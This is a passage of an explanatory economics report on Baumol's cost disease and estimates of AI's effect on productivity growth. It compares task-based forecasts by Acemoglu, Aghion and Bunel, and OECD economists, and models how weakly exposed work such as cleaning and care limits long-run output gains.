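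Governments would reduce useful output by keeping workers in factories. In the lamp economy with fixed proportions, 50 workers stuck in restaurants could still serve only 500 meals, so 500 of the 1,000 lamps would go unused. Letting workers move raises output from 500 of each to 667. Filippucci, Gal and Schief prove a more general version of this point in a supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*. If workers cannot leave the fast industry, its prices have to fall even further to sell the extra output, and the loss in value outweighs the apparent gain. The three economists, who have also forecast a Baumol effect from AI, add that faster growth in one industry holds back the total only when the elasticity is below 1.

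### The record in health care and hospitality

Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez also give figures for individual service industries. The table shows each industry's average yearly growth in output per hour from 1970 to 2017, and the change in its share of the economy in percentage points.

| Industry | UK productivity growth | US productivity growth | Change in UK share | Change in US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
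| Health | 1.0% | −0.3% | +4 | +3 |
| Accommodation and food | −0.2% | 0.1% | +1 | +1 |
| Business services | 0.4% | −0.1% | +15 | +9 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 1.4% | 2.5% | −1 | −2 |
| Whole economy | 1.6% | 1.4% | – | – |

Hotels and restaurants fit Baumol's description of an industry with slow productivity growth. On these figures, their output per hour worked was about 9% lower in 2017 than in 1970 in the UK, and about 5% higher in the US. Their share of the economy still rose a little in both countries, although Baumol expected fine restaurants to shrink. Perhaps this is because richer people eat out and travel more.

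The figures for health care are harder to interpret. Output per hour rose by about 60% in the UK over the 47 years and fell by about 13% in the US. British and American hospitals adopted many of the same drugs, scanners and operations, so much of the gap probably comes from how each country's statisticians measure treatment. In other countries with data for the whole period, growth ranged from −1.2% a year in Greece to 2.4% in Ireland. In both the UK and the US, output per hour grew more slowly in health care than in the whole economy, but the exact rates are unreliable.

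Duernecker and colleagues found that since 1947 US productivity had grown by 1.04% a year in accommodation, not far below the 1.24% average for all services, but had fallen by 0.50% a year in restaurants and bars. Productivity grew by 0.69% a year in doctors' offices and other outpatient care, and by only 0.11% a year in hospitals and nursing homes.

These figures measure output per unit of skill-adjusted labour, so an industry that hires better-educated staff has to produce more to keep its measured productivity the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Selected Service-Providing Industries* (2025) uses a simpler measure, output per hour, and reports that it has grown over the long term in full-service restaurants. The series that end in 2017 also exclude the 15% jump in sales per restaurant employee that Goolsbee and colleagues traced to takeaway meals.

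Business services slowed British economic growth more than health care or hospitality did. Their share of the economy rose by 15 percentage points, while their productivity grew by 0.4% a year. The group includes lawyers, accountants and consultants, whose work scores high on most measures of AI exposure. It also appears to include property, where much of the output is the use of buildings. If AI speeds up the group's office work, it could reduce one of the largest past sources of slow growth, even if nursing and cooking don't change.

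### Services that sped up

Baumol underestimated how much more productive shops could become. He knew that self-service and supermarkets had raised their productivity, but he did not think such gains could continue indefinitely. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in US retail trade more than tripled from 1987 to 2024, rising by 3.2% a year. In wholesale trade it rose by 2.4% a year. Productivity increased in all but three of 46 detailed trade industries.

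Shops and warehouses do a lot of counting, ordering and tracking, which computers do well. A supermarket that scans every item at the till can reorder stock without sending anyone to count the shelves. Once shops and wholesalers reorganised around such systems, they could handle far more goods with the same staff. In wholesale trade, output grew by 2.7% a year from 1987 to 2025, while hours worked grew by 0.3% a year.

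Some of the measured productivity growth in wholesaling comes from better products rather than better work. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output, so a wholesaler's productivity can rise even if its staff ship the same number of boxes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth at 9.3% a year among wholesalers of commercial equipment, including computers, and at 0.3% among those selling lumber and building supplies.

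Productivity growth in other services sped up in the late 1990s. Triplett and Bosworth (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, studied 27 US service industries and found that output per worker grew by an average of 2.5% a year from 1995 to 2000, almost as fast as in the whole economy. Growth had accelerated in 15 of the 22 industries with data back to 1977. They announced that "Baumol's Disease has been cured". In a later study, they found that service industries accounted for 80% of information technology's contribution to US productivity growth between 1995 and 2001.

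That announcement was premature. It relied on five boom years, and one industry, brokerage, had a large influence on the result. Without brokerage, the average acceleration across the 22 industries falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.8. Duernecker and colleagues found that productivity growth in the faster services slowed again, mostly after 2000. Even in the 1990s, the shift towards slower industries was still reducing total growth, which can happen while services as a group speed up.

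The timing of the acceleration is more informative for AI. New computers and software accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.4 points, and most of the rest came from higher TFP, which includes better ways of organising work. Triplett and Bosworth note that computers were already raising productivity in services well before 1995, and cite research by the consultancy McKinsey in which rapid gains often came from technology that firms had owned for ten or twenty years. Productivity grew fastest in wholesale trade between 1987 and 2007, but in retail between 2019 and 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The latest yearly figures do not yet show a broad acceleration from AI. *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that productivity rose in only 15 of 30 selected service industries in 2025, and that software publishers gained the most, at 12.9%.

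The record only partly supports Baumol's argument that an industry's technology largely determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly. Duernecker and colleagues called a service "progressive" if its productivity grew faster than the services average and "stagnant" if it grew more slowly. Between the first and second halves of the post-war period, 15 of 37 service industries switched groups, but 11 of those went from progressive to stagnant and only four went the other way.

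They also found that stagnant services' share of spending on services rose until the 1970s and then levelled off, although their share of employment kept rising. In the model that Duernecker and colleagues fitted to these data, people substitute fairly readily between stagnant and other services, so stagnant services never come to dominate the economy. The model therefore predicts a smaller drag on US growth. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez, using a different model, also expect the US drag to fade, but they forecast that 14 western European countries, not including the UK, will continue to lose about 0.35 percentage points of growth a year.

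Shops are an encouraging but loose precedent for hospitals and restaurants. Computers changed shops by taking over information work and making it easier to move goods in bulk. Keeping patient records and taking hotel bookings are similar work, but washing a patient or making a bed is not. Hospitals and hotels have also had computers for decades, yet their measured productivity has grown slowly.

### Errors in the figures

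Some of the slow productivity growth in services may be a measurement error. Measured productivity fell over the whole post-war period in seven of the 37 service industries, which is hard to believe of so many industries for so long. Duernecker and colleagues give restaurants as an example. If expensive restaurants with many staff replace cheap ones, and statisticians count the extra staff but not the better food, measured productivity falls even though actual productivity may have risen. In their model, correcting such errors would reduce the future drag on productivity growth.

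Errors can also make a service look more productive than it is. In the same data, productivity in social assistance, which includes childcare and help for elderly people at home, grew by 2.3% a year, faster than in retail. Over seven decades, that would be roughly a fivefold rise. Childminders don't look after five times as many children as they did in 1947, so either the quality of care has improved enormously or the figure is wrong.

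*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* adds that businesses buy many services to produce other things. If a factory hands its bookkeeping to an accounting firm whose productivity grows by 1% a year, the factory benefits from that growth on top of its own. Moving work to the accounting firm can then raise total productivity growth, even though productivity grows more slowly in accounting than in manufacturing. This weakens Baumol's argument for office services and contract cleaning, but does little to weaken it for nursing or restaurant meals, which people mostly consume directly.

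Workers who move to another industry may also differ from those who stay. Suppose four people in a factory make 14, 12, 8 and 6 lamps an hour, an average of 10. The two slower workers move to a hotel, where they each clean 8 rooms a day and the two existing cleaners each clean 12. The factory's average rises to 13 lamps, and the hotel's falls from 12 rooms to 10. The shrinking industry therefore looks progressive in the statistics and the growing one looks stagnant, although nobody has become better or worse at either job.

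Duernecker and colleagues partly address this problem by counting an hour of highly paid labour as more than an hour of low-paid labour. They still find a drag, but a smaller one than Nordhaus found. Their adjustment accounts for differences between broad groups of workers, such as graduates and non-graduates, but not for whether a particular factory worker would make a good cleaner, so the true drag may be even smaller.

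### Where new US jobs are expected

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) show the US gaining 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5%, between 2025 and 2035. Private health care and social assistance would add 2.2 million of them, or about 37%. Accommodation and food services would add 607,400, or about 10%, while retail would lose 27,500. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that home health and personal care aides would account for 847,300 of the new jobs, and that registered nurses are also among the occupations expected to add the most.

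These numbers show employment growing in care and shrinking in shops, where productivity has risen quickly. This pattern seems to fit Baumol's argument, but the bureau attributes the growth in health care mainly to an ageing population and more chronic disease. Americans would therefore need more carers even if productivity grew equally fast everywhere.

The expected shift is also smaller than it may seem from the 37% figure, because total employment grows so little. Health care and social assistance would rise from about 13.6% of US jobs to 14.4%. If productivity in the sector grew 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than in the rest of the economy, roughly as it did from 1970 to 2017, that shift would reduce annual productivity growth by only about 0.01 points by 2035.

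AI could make the shift much larger, but the projections are not designed to show that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology and productivity will advance much as they have in the past, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. It does adjust for AI where its staff find convincing evidence, mostly in computing, media, legal and business occupations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

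AI would change the bureau's employment projections only if it raised productivity more in some industries than in others, for example much more in offices than in hospitals. The bureau has no data on how the gains would differ and chose not to guess.

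## Estimates of the gain over the next ten years

The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose not to estimate how AI's gains will differ between industries, but other economists have published estimates. Most multiply the share of work that AI speeds up by the saving on that work. The estimates for the US range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to more than one point, mainly because economists use different numbers in this calculation.

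### From one task to the whole economy

The sum relies on Hulten's theorem, a result about how small improvements add up:

TFP gain ≈ Σ (activity's share of the economy × cost saving in that activity)

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5% of all costs and AI makes it 20% cheaper. This frees people and equipment worth 1% of the economy's output. If they can produce other things of the same value, TFP rises by about 1%.

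The theorem assumes that prices reflect both what things are worth to buyers and what they cost to make, so that a bookkeeper who is no longer needed is about as valuable in the next job. It also assumes that the change is small. If AI made bookkeeping ten times as productive, the saving would be 90% of 5%, or 4.5%. The true gain would be 4.7% if firms wanted no more bookkeeping per unit of output than before, but about 12% if they kept spending 5% of their budgets on it. If AI cut the cost of bookkeeping by only 20%, the gain would be almost the same in both cases.

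### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Nobel laureate, produced the best-known low estimate by multiplying four numbers in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025).

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% | The 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues |
| Share of exposed work where using AI pays | 23% | A 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues |
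| Saving on labour in that work | 27% | Two experiments, on writing and customer service |
| Labour's share of the cost of that work | About 53% | His adjustment for the mix of labour and capital in exposed work |

The first two give the share of work that AI will affect within ten years, and the last two give the saving on it:

0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6% of work

0.27 × 0.53 = about 14.4% of its cost

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66% more TFP after ten years

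The estimated gain is about 0.07 percentage points a year. At that rate, someone who now produces $80 of output an hour would produce roughly 50 cents more an hour in ten years.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because someone can check the result. In harder tasks, such as deciding whether a confused patient is getting worse, the right answer depends on the circumstances, and often nobody can check it afterwards. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53%. A 2024 draft has slightly higher figures, 0.71% and 0.55%.

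Acemoglu has barely changed his view since. In June 2026 he expected TFP to rise by roughly 0.55% over the decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He expected GDP to rise more, by 1% to 1.5%, because firms also invest in new equipment. He said that really large gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

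Acemoglu's 2024 draft, which estimated a gain of 0.71 percentage points over ten years, drew immediate criticism. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) called that gain plausible for a single year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that he leaves out AI's effect on research, which could matter more than any saving on existing tasks. This is a fair criticism of the paper as an assessment of AI in general, but it matters less for a ten-year estimate because new discoveries take years to reach factories and hospitals.

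### Which of his inputs are out of date

The 23% figure is the weakest input. It is an estimate of the share of computer vision tasks, which involve interpreting images, that US firms could automate profitably at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, point out that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper in a decade. In the vision study's projections, the profitable share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall by about 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. The figure is also a poor guide to chatbots, which are easier to set up. A small shop can start using a chatbot within a day, but may not find it worthwhile to set up a camera system that checks its shelves.

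Acemoglu's exposure figure of 19.9% is also old, and probably low. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the same kind of tasks, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.37, all above Acemoglu's figure.

His 27% saving has held up better. Filippucci and colleagues collected seven studies of AI in specific tasks and found an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three studies of coding. These averages mix studies that report time saved with studies that report extra output, and the two measures differ when the gain is large. A writer who saves 40% of the time on each piece can produce 67% more pieces an hour. If every result is converted to extra output, the average rises to 57%.

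Acemoglu's calculation uses the share of cost that AI saves, so the larger figure would be the wrong one to use. Converting all seven results to time saved gives an average of about 33%, or 28% without coding, which is almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed. Nurses in the German care homes also spent 28% less time on documentation after they got the speech app.

However, all seven studies tested tools from 2020 to 2023. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that people increasingly give its AI long tasks to do alone, and the saving on such a task can be far above 30%. But ordinary workplaces may save less than the experiments suggest. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* notes that researchers prompt participants to use AI and often train them, while in one survey only 36% of workers felt they had received proper training.

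The last input is what AI is assumed to save. Acemoglu counts only labour. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also count capital, because a worker who finishes sooner frees a desk and a computer. They therefore treat the whole time saving as a gain in TFP, which nearly doubles the result. The true gain is probably somewhere in between, because a firm that needs fewer hours of office work can eventually rent a smaller office, but not right away.

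### How Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with larger numbers:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8% more TFP after ten years

That is 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. The 0.50 is the profitable share if computing costs fall by 22% a year, and the 0.40 is the average result of three experiments, including one on coding. Using the lowest and then the highest value they considered reasonable for each input, they got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points.

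The 60% exposure figure does not belong in the formula. It is the share of US workers in occupations that are highly exposed on the IMF measure, which only ranks occupations and does not show how much of the work in each one AI could speed up. If 30% of work is exposed and the other inputs stay the same, the ten-year gain falls from 6.8% to 3.4%, or about 0.34 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate based on the effects of electricity and computing. Productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around electric motors. In the US it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the spread of computers and the internet. If AI has a similar effect, annual productivity growth will rise by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points.

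This comparison doesn't require guesses about tasks and savings, but it assumes that AI is comparable to the two most successful technologies of the past century. It also attributes all of the acceleration to one technology. Electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity because factories first had to replace the central shaft that drove all their machines. Aghion and Bunel date the start of AI to the 1990s, when machine learning took off, so they expect its gains soon. Dating it to ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put most of the gains in the 2050s.

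### The sum with newer inputs

Newer evidence supports an exposure of about 30%, near the middle of the seven models' ratings. Filippucci and colleagues project that between 30% and 60% of US firms will use AI systematically by 2034, so 45% is a reasonable middle value for use. The seven task studies support a saving of 33%. The table shows the effect of changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, then together.

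| Change to Acemoglu's sum | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposure of 30% instead of 19.9% | 1.0% |
| Use in 45% of exposed work instead of 23% | 1.3% |
| Saving of 33% instead of 27% | 0.8% |
| Capital savings counted as well | 1.2% |
| First three changes together | 2.4% |
| All four changes | 4.5% |

The updated calculation gives a gain of between 0.24 and 0.45 percentage points a year, several times Acemoglu's estimate but well below Aghion and Bunel's. The result depends most on how much of the exposed work people actually do with AI, and almost as much on whether the calculation includes capital. Moving from slow to fast adoption within the OECD's range doubles the total. The choice among existing task studies affects the result least, but because of the studies' age, the saving they measure is the input most likely to differ from the value assumed. A saving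 of 66% would also double the total.

This formula can give large gains even without general intelligence. Suppose AI could speed up 37% of work, firms used it for 60% of that work, and it halved the cost of the work it was used for, including capital. TFP would then rise by 11% in ten years, or about 1.1 points a year. None of these values is far outside the present evidence, but all three would have to be high at once.

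Anthropic estimates a gain of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. According to *AI Economics* (2026), this estimate uses the same accounting framework as Acemoglu's. Its inputs come from records of Claude use. People bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so the savings in those conversations are probably larger than the savings on exposed work in general.

### Gains by industry

None of these sums distinguishes a bank from a restaurant. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, built a model that does. They first estimate each industry's gain over ten years:

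industry's gain = saving on exposed tasks × share of its tasks exposed × share of firms using AI

*Miracle or Myth?* uses a saving of 30% everywhere. It measures exposure by applying the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to the mix of occupations in each industry. Slides with the same title by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) show that they based their adoption rates of 23% and 40% on how quickly US firms took up electricity, computers and the internet.

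In finance, information technology and professional services, 50% of tasks are exposed to a language model alone and up to 80% with added software. In farming, mining and construction, the figures are about 10% and 30%. Putting these shares into the formula gives the following gains.

| Industries | 23% adoption, language model alone | 40% adoption, with added software |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-intensive services | 3.5% | 9.6% |
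| Manual industries | 0.7% | 3.6% |

Accommodation and food belongs with the manual industries. In the slides, it has the second-lowest exposure of 43 industries, above only agriculture. Health and social care has the tenth-highest exposure, ahead of nearly all manufacturing, which fits nurses' middling to high scores on several measures.

A later version of the model has a wider gap between industries. An abstract in the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) gives gains from 0.1 percentage points in manual industries to 3 points in knowledge-intensive services. It describes these as cumulative gains over the decade, but they make sense only as annual rates, because the same abstract forecasts gains of up to 0.9 points a year for the whole economy. That is about 9% in ten years, and an economy cannot gain 9% if its best industries gain only 3%. The earlier slides also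 show ten-year gains for single industries on a scale that runs to 25%. Even as an annual rate, 3 points is close to the most the formula could produce with a 30% saving, so it must describe industries where nearly every firm uses AI for nearly everything.

### Putting the industries together

The second step is to combine the industries' gains. Filippucci and colleagues divide the total into three parts: the direct gains, the benefit to industries that buy from one another, and a Baumol effect, which arises if the industries that gain least take up a larger share of the economy.

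Even hotels can benefit from AI when it lowers the price of what they buy from other industries. Suppose a hotel spends 10% of its revenue on accounting, marketing and booking software, and these become 20% cheaper. The hotel can cut its prices by 2% even though its cleaners work no faster. The productivity gain will appear in the statistics for its suppliers, but the hotel's guests will benefit from the lower prices.

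In the model, buyers combine the output of all industries according to this formula:

Y = (Σ α_i × c_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here c_i is how much people consume from industry i, α_i reflects how much they want it, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The total gain is then:

growth in TFP = Σ (λ_i × growth in productivity of industry i) + Baumol effect

λ_i is the industry's sales divided by GDP. The sum is Hulten's theorem for industries that sell to one another, and the last term corrects it for changes in prices and spending.

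Whether the Baumol effect lowers the total depends on σ. Suppose AI raises one industry's productivity by a factor a₁ and the rest of the economy's by a smaller factor a₂, and workers can move between industries. Spending on the faster industry relative to the rest then changes by a factor of (a₁/a₂)^(σ−1). When σ is 1, the industry's share of spending stays the same. When σ is below 1, its share shrinks, so its gains count for less. When σ is above 1, spending shifts towards it and the total rises by more than the sum of the industries' separate gains.

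The US computer industry is an extreme case. In Filippucci and colleagues' data, productivity in computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. The formula above gives an elasticity of about 0.9. The true elasticity may have been higher, because American firms also moved production abroad, which would have reduced the industry's share anyway.

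A small version of the model shows how much the Baumol effect can reduce the overall gain. It assumes that a quarter of the economy becomes 25% more productive over ten years and the other three-quarters becomes 3% more productive. The table gives the resulting rise in total output if the number of workers stays the same.

| How buyers respond | Workers can change industry | Workers stay where they are |
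|---|---|---|
| Spending shares stay the same (σ = 1) | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Weak response to prices (σ = 0.5) | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| Fixed proportions (σ = 0) | 7.7% | 3.0% |

The loss is severe only in the bottom right corner, where workers can't easily move between industries and buyers respond little to lower prices, so the extra output goes to waste. If either workers can move or buyers respond, the loss stays small. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) finds the same in its full model of 65 US industries.

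The worst case is unlikely over ten years. A 50-year-old lawyer may never retrain as a nurse, but every year some people retire and others choose a first career, so the mix of workers can change considerably in a decade. American industry data also suggest that buyers respond to prices, though not strongly.

The loss grows as the gains become larger and more uneven. If AI doubled productivity in the exposed quarter of the example, total output would rise by 22% with constant spending shares but by only 17% with fixed proportions, even if everyone could change industry. Filippucci and colleagues tested a similar case, with gains of 100% on exposed tasks in the three most exposed industries, and warned that demand for those industries' services could become saturated.

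Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) forecasts that AI will raise TFP by 1.5% by 2035, with its largest contribution to annual growth, 0.2 percentage points, in 2032. In this forecast, shifts between industries add a lasting 0.04 points a year, because the industries most exposed to AI already had faster productivity growth. In the other forecast, these shifts lower growth (a Baumol drag), but in both the effect is small compared with the direct gains.

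### Forecasts for the US and the UK

The OECD economists have raised their estimates for the US as they revised their assumptions about adoption.

| Work by Filippucci and colleagues | What it measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | TFP | 0.25–0.6 |
| 2024 model | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.9 |
| 2025 study of the G7 countries | Labour productivity | 0.4–1.3 |
| 2026 model of 65 industries | TFP | Up to 0.9 |

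The 2026 figure and the top of the 2025 range probably reflect much the same forecast, though the 2026 figure looks lower. When TFP rises, firms find it worthwhile to add equipment, which raises output per hour further. If capital earns a third of income and grows in line with output, labour productivity rises one and a half times as much as TFP, so a TFP gain of 0.9 points raises labour productivity by about 1.35 points. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), published between the two, estimated a TFP gain of 0.3 to 0.7 points.

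*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in both the US and the UK. The low estimate assumes that AI spreads as slowly as electricity did and keeps its 2023 capabilities. The high estimate assumes that it spreads as fast as mobile phones did and that added software expands its capabilities. For comparison, computers and the internet contributed about 1 to 1.5 points a year during the American boom that began in the mid-1990s.

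The OECD model forecasts the same gain for the US and the UK, although 41% of US workers and only 33% of UK workers are weakly exposed on the IMF measure. The model weights industries by the value of what they produce, and the five most exposed industries make up about a quarter of the US economy and 23% of the British one. In Japan, Italy and Germany they make up about 15%. Some G7 countries have forecast gains up to 50% smaller than those of the US and UK, partly because these industries make up less of their economies and partly because the researchers expect their firms to adopt AI more slowly.

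The British forecast is less certain than the American one because the UK had no survey of AI use comparable with those of most other G7 countries. The researchers instead estimated its current adoption from its digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. A different method, based on trends in investment in software and research, gives a larger gap between the US and Europe. At the American Economic Association session where Filippucci and colleagues presented their model, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues used this method to forecast up to 1 percentage point of labour productivity growth a year for the US but only about 0.3 for Europe.

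Trade could narrow such gaps, because a country that is slow to adopt AI can still buy cheaper software and financial services from one that adopts it quickly. *AI meets trade* (2026) models this effect across many countries and forecasts gains in real income per head of 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year. Countries still need to adopt AI themselves to stay competitive in the industries it affects most. Imports help little with weakly exposed work such as hotel cleaning, which has to be done on site.

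### What productivity figures show so far

Gains as large as those in the faster scenarios are not yet visible in American TFP. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that TFP grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after removing the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder. Fortune (2026) describes Federal Reserve research that likewise finds solid growth in output per hour but little in TFP. One year's figure is weak evidence about AI, because it also reflects everything else that affects productivity. The OECD forecasts are also ten-year averages, and technologies usually spread slowly at first.

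Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity since late 2022 has grown faster in industries that use more AI. But a few industries account for most of the national improvement, and AI use explains little of it. Accommodation and food, like mining and construction, is among the sectors that use AI least, according to EIG's *Understanding AI and productivity*.

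Early adopters may lose output at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues reported that American manufacturers became less productive when they introduced industrial AI but gained later. The losses were largest at older firms. If offices follow the same path, a few years of weak productivity figures would not rule out a sizeable gain by the mid-2030s.

### How much weakly exposed work lowers the total

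The updated version of Acemoglu's calculation multiplies exposure (30%), use (45%), the saving (33%) and labour's share (53%) to get a gain of 2.4%. Suppose that a third of all work, by cost, is in weakly exposed jobs, where 10% of tasks are exposed, and that 40% of tasks are exposed in the rest. The average is still 30%. The table gives the results of changing one assumption at a time, which can show what keeps the gain small.

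| Change | TFP gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| The weakly exposed third becomes as exposed as the rest | 3.2% |
| AI saves twice as much on each task it helps with | 4.7% |
| All firms use AI for all exposed tasks | 5.3% |
| Every task in the other two-thirds becomes exposed | 5.5% |

On these assumptions, the low exposure of jobs such as cleaning and cooking reduces the economy's gain by about a quarter. The Baumol effect would add a few per cent to that loss if workers can move. Incomplete adoption and the work in exposed jobs that AI cannot speed up, such as a lawyer's hours in court or a registered nurse's at the bedside, each reduce the gain by more than half.

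The share of the possible gain lost to weak exposure depends on how exposed tasks are divided between the two groups. If the weakly exposed third had no exposed tasks and the others had 45%, raising that third to 45% would increase the gain from 2.4% to 3.6%. Weak exposure would then reduce the possible gain by a third instead of a quarter.

Robots are the most direct way to raise that third's exposure. Filippucci and colleagues ran a scenario in which AI combined with robotics also speeds up physical tasks. It produced larger gains than their main scenarios, even with unresponsive demand and workers who cannot change industry. The scenario assumes that 40% of firms adopt the technology within ten years. Robots are still too expensive for nearly all job tasks, so their costs would have to fall very quickly for that many firms to adopt them.

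## How far weakly exposed work can hold back long-run growth

Over ten years, low exposure in jobs such as cleaning and cooking might reduce AI's possible gain to the US economy by about a quarter. The reduction isn't larger because AI's savings on other work are still modest. Over several decades those savings could become enormous, and the work that AI barely changes would then limit output much more.

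### The ceiling

Suppose a share w of workers have weakly exposed jobs in which productivity never changes, while AI multiplies everyone else's productivity by g. Suppose also that people buy the two kinds of output in fixed proportions, and that workers can move between jobs. To produce F times as much of everything, the economy needs wF of its workers in weakly exposed jobs and (1 − w)F/g in the others. These have to add up to the whole workforce, so:

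F = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/g)

On the IMF measure, w, the share of workers in weakly exposed jobs, is 0.41 in the US and 0.33 in the UK. If AI makes all other workers 25% more productive, output rises by 13% in the US and 15% in the UK. As g grows without limit, the last term disappears and F, the factor by which output grows, approaches 1/w, which is about 2.4 for the US and 3.0 for the UK. As F nears that limit, nearly everyone would have a weakly exposed job.

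The ceiling is higher if buyers respond to prices. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, the formula becomes:

F = (w + (1 − w) × g^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The table gives output as a multiple of its present level.

| Productivity in exposed jobs | US, fixed proportions | UK, fixed proportions | US, elasticity 0.5 | UK, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.16 |
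| 2 times | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 9.2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between exposed and weakly exposed output is 1 or more, weakly exposed work puts no ceiling on total output, because people keep spending at least as large a share of their money on exposed output as it gets cheaper.

Weakly exposed work therefore matters most when gains elsewhere are large. Raising g from 1.25 to 2 increases the US output gain from 13% to 42%, even with fixed proportions. Raising it from 10 to 100 would add only 13% to output. If productivity in exposed jobs doubled every ten years, US output would grow by 3.6% a year in the first decade, then by 2.4%, 1.4% and 0.8% a year in the next three. The elasticity hardly matters in the top row, which is why the Baumol effect is so small in the ten-year forecasts.

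These ceilings are rough, partly because w should be a share of spending, while the IMF figures are shares of jobs. Weakly exposed jobs tend to be badly paid, so their share of pay is smaller than their share of jobs. With the illustrative pay shares of 33% for the US and 26% for the UK, the fixed-proportions ceilings would rise to about 3.0 and 3.8.

A larger error makes the ceiling too high. The formula assumes that AI can speed up every hour of an exposed job, including a lawyer's hours in court. Henseke and colleagues estimated that 47% of the activities in the average British job would stay unexposed even if firms built all the software. Using that share instead of the 33% would lower the British ceiling from 3.0 to 2.1.

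The ceiling would also rise by about a third over thirty years if productivity in weakly exposed jobs grew by just 1% a year. If machines became able to do some of the weakly exposed work, w would shrink and the ceiling would rise further.

### Why people can go on earning most of the income

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models an economy in which w keeps shrinking. Output combines many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution between them below 1. People do each task until it is automated, after which machines do it. The tasks that people still do are weak links, which means they are necessary and limit total output however productive the others become.

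Automating more tasks raises machines' share of the economy, but the Baumol effect lowers it as automated output becomes cheaper. Machines took over much of the work in farming, for example, and farming's share of GDP fell towards zero.

In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Eventually people do almost none of the tasks, yet they still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Growth settles at a steady rate. Continual automation is therefore consistent with most of the twentieth century in the United States, when neither the growth rate nor labour's share of income changed much.

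Aghion and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to research. If AI does all of it, each discovery speeds up the next, and income in the model becomes infinite within a finite time, though a real economy would first run into some other limit, such as land or energy. If scientists still have to do some of the research, such as deciding which hypothesis to test, they limit the pace of discovery and growth doesn't explode. But with an elasticity of exactly 1, growth can explode even while people still do some of the tasks, so these results, like the ceiling, depend on the elasticity.

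### Fitting the model to American history

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a similar model and fitted it to US data since 1950. They combine tasks into output with the formula that Filippucci and colleagues use for industries, multiplied by a term for everything else that affects productivity. The amount of each task that gets done is:

amount of a task = machine productivity × capital used + human productivity × labour used

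The plus sign means that machines and people can replace each other within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to a machine when its cost falls to that of a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. If a machine and a worker each wash a load of sheets for $10, and the machine improves by 3.6% a year relative to the worker, after twenty years the machine will cost about half as much as the worker for the same load.

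Three other assumptions matter. First, tasks never go back from machines to people. Second, the tasks that firms automate next use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard tends to be easier for machines. Third, the list of tasks is fixed, so a tractor counts as a new way to do the existing task of tilling soil.

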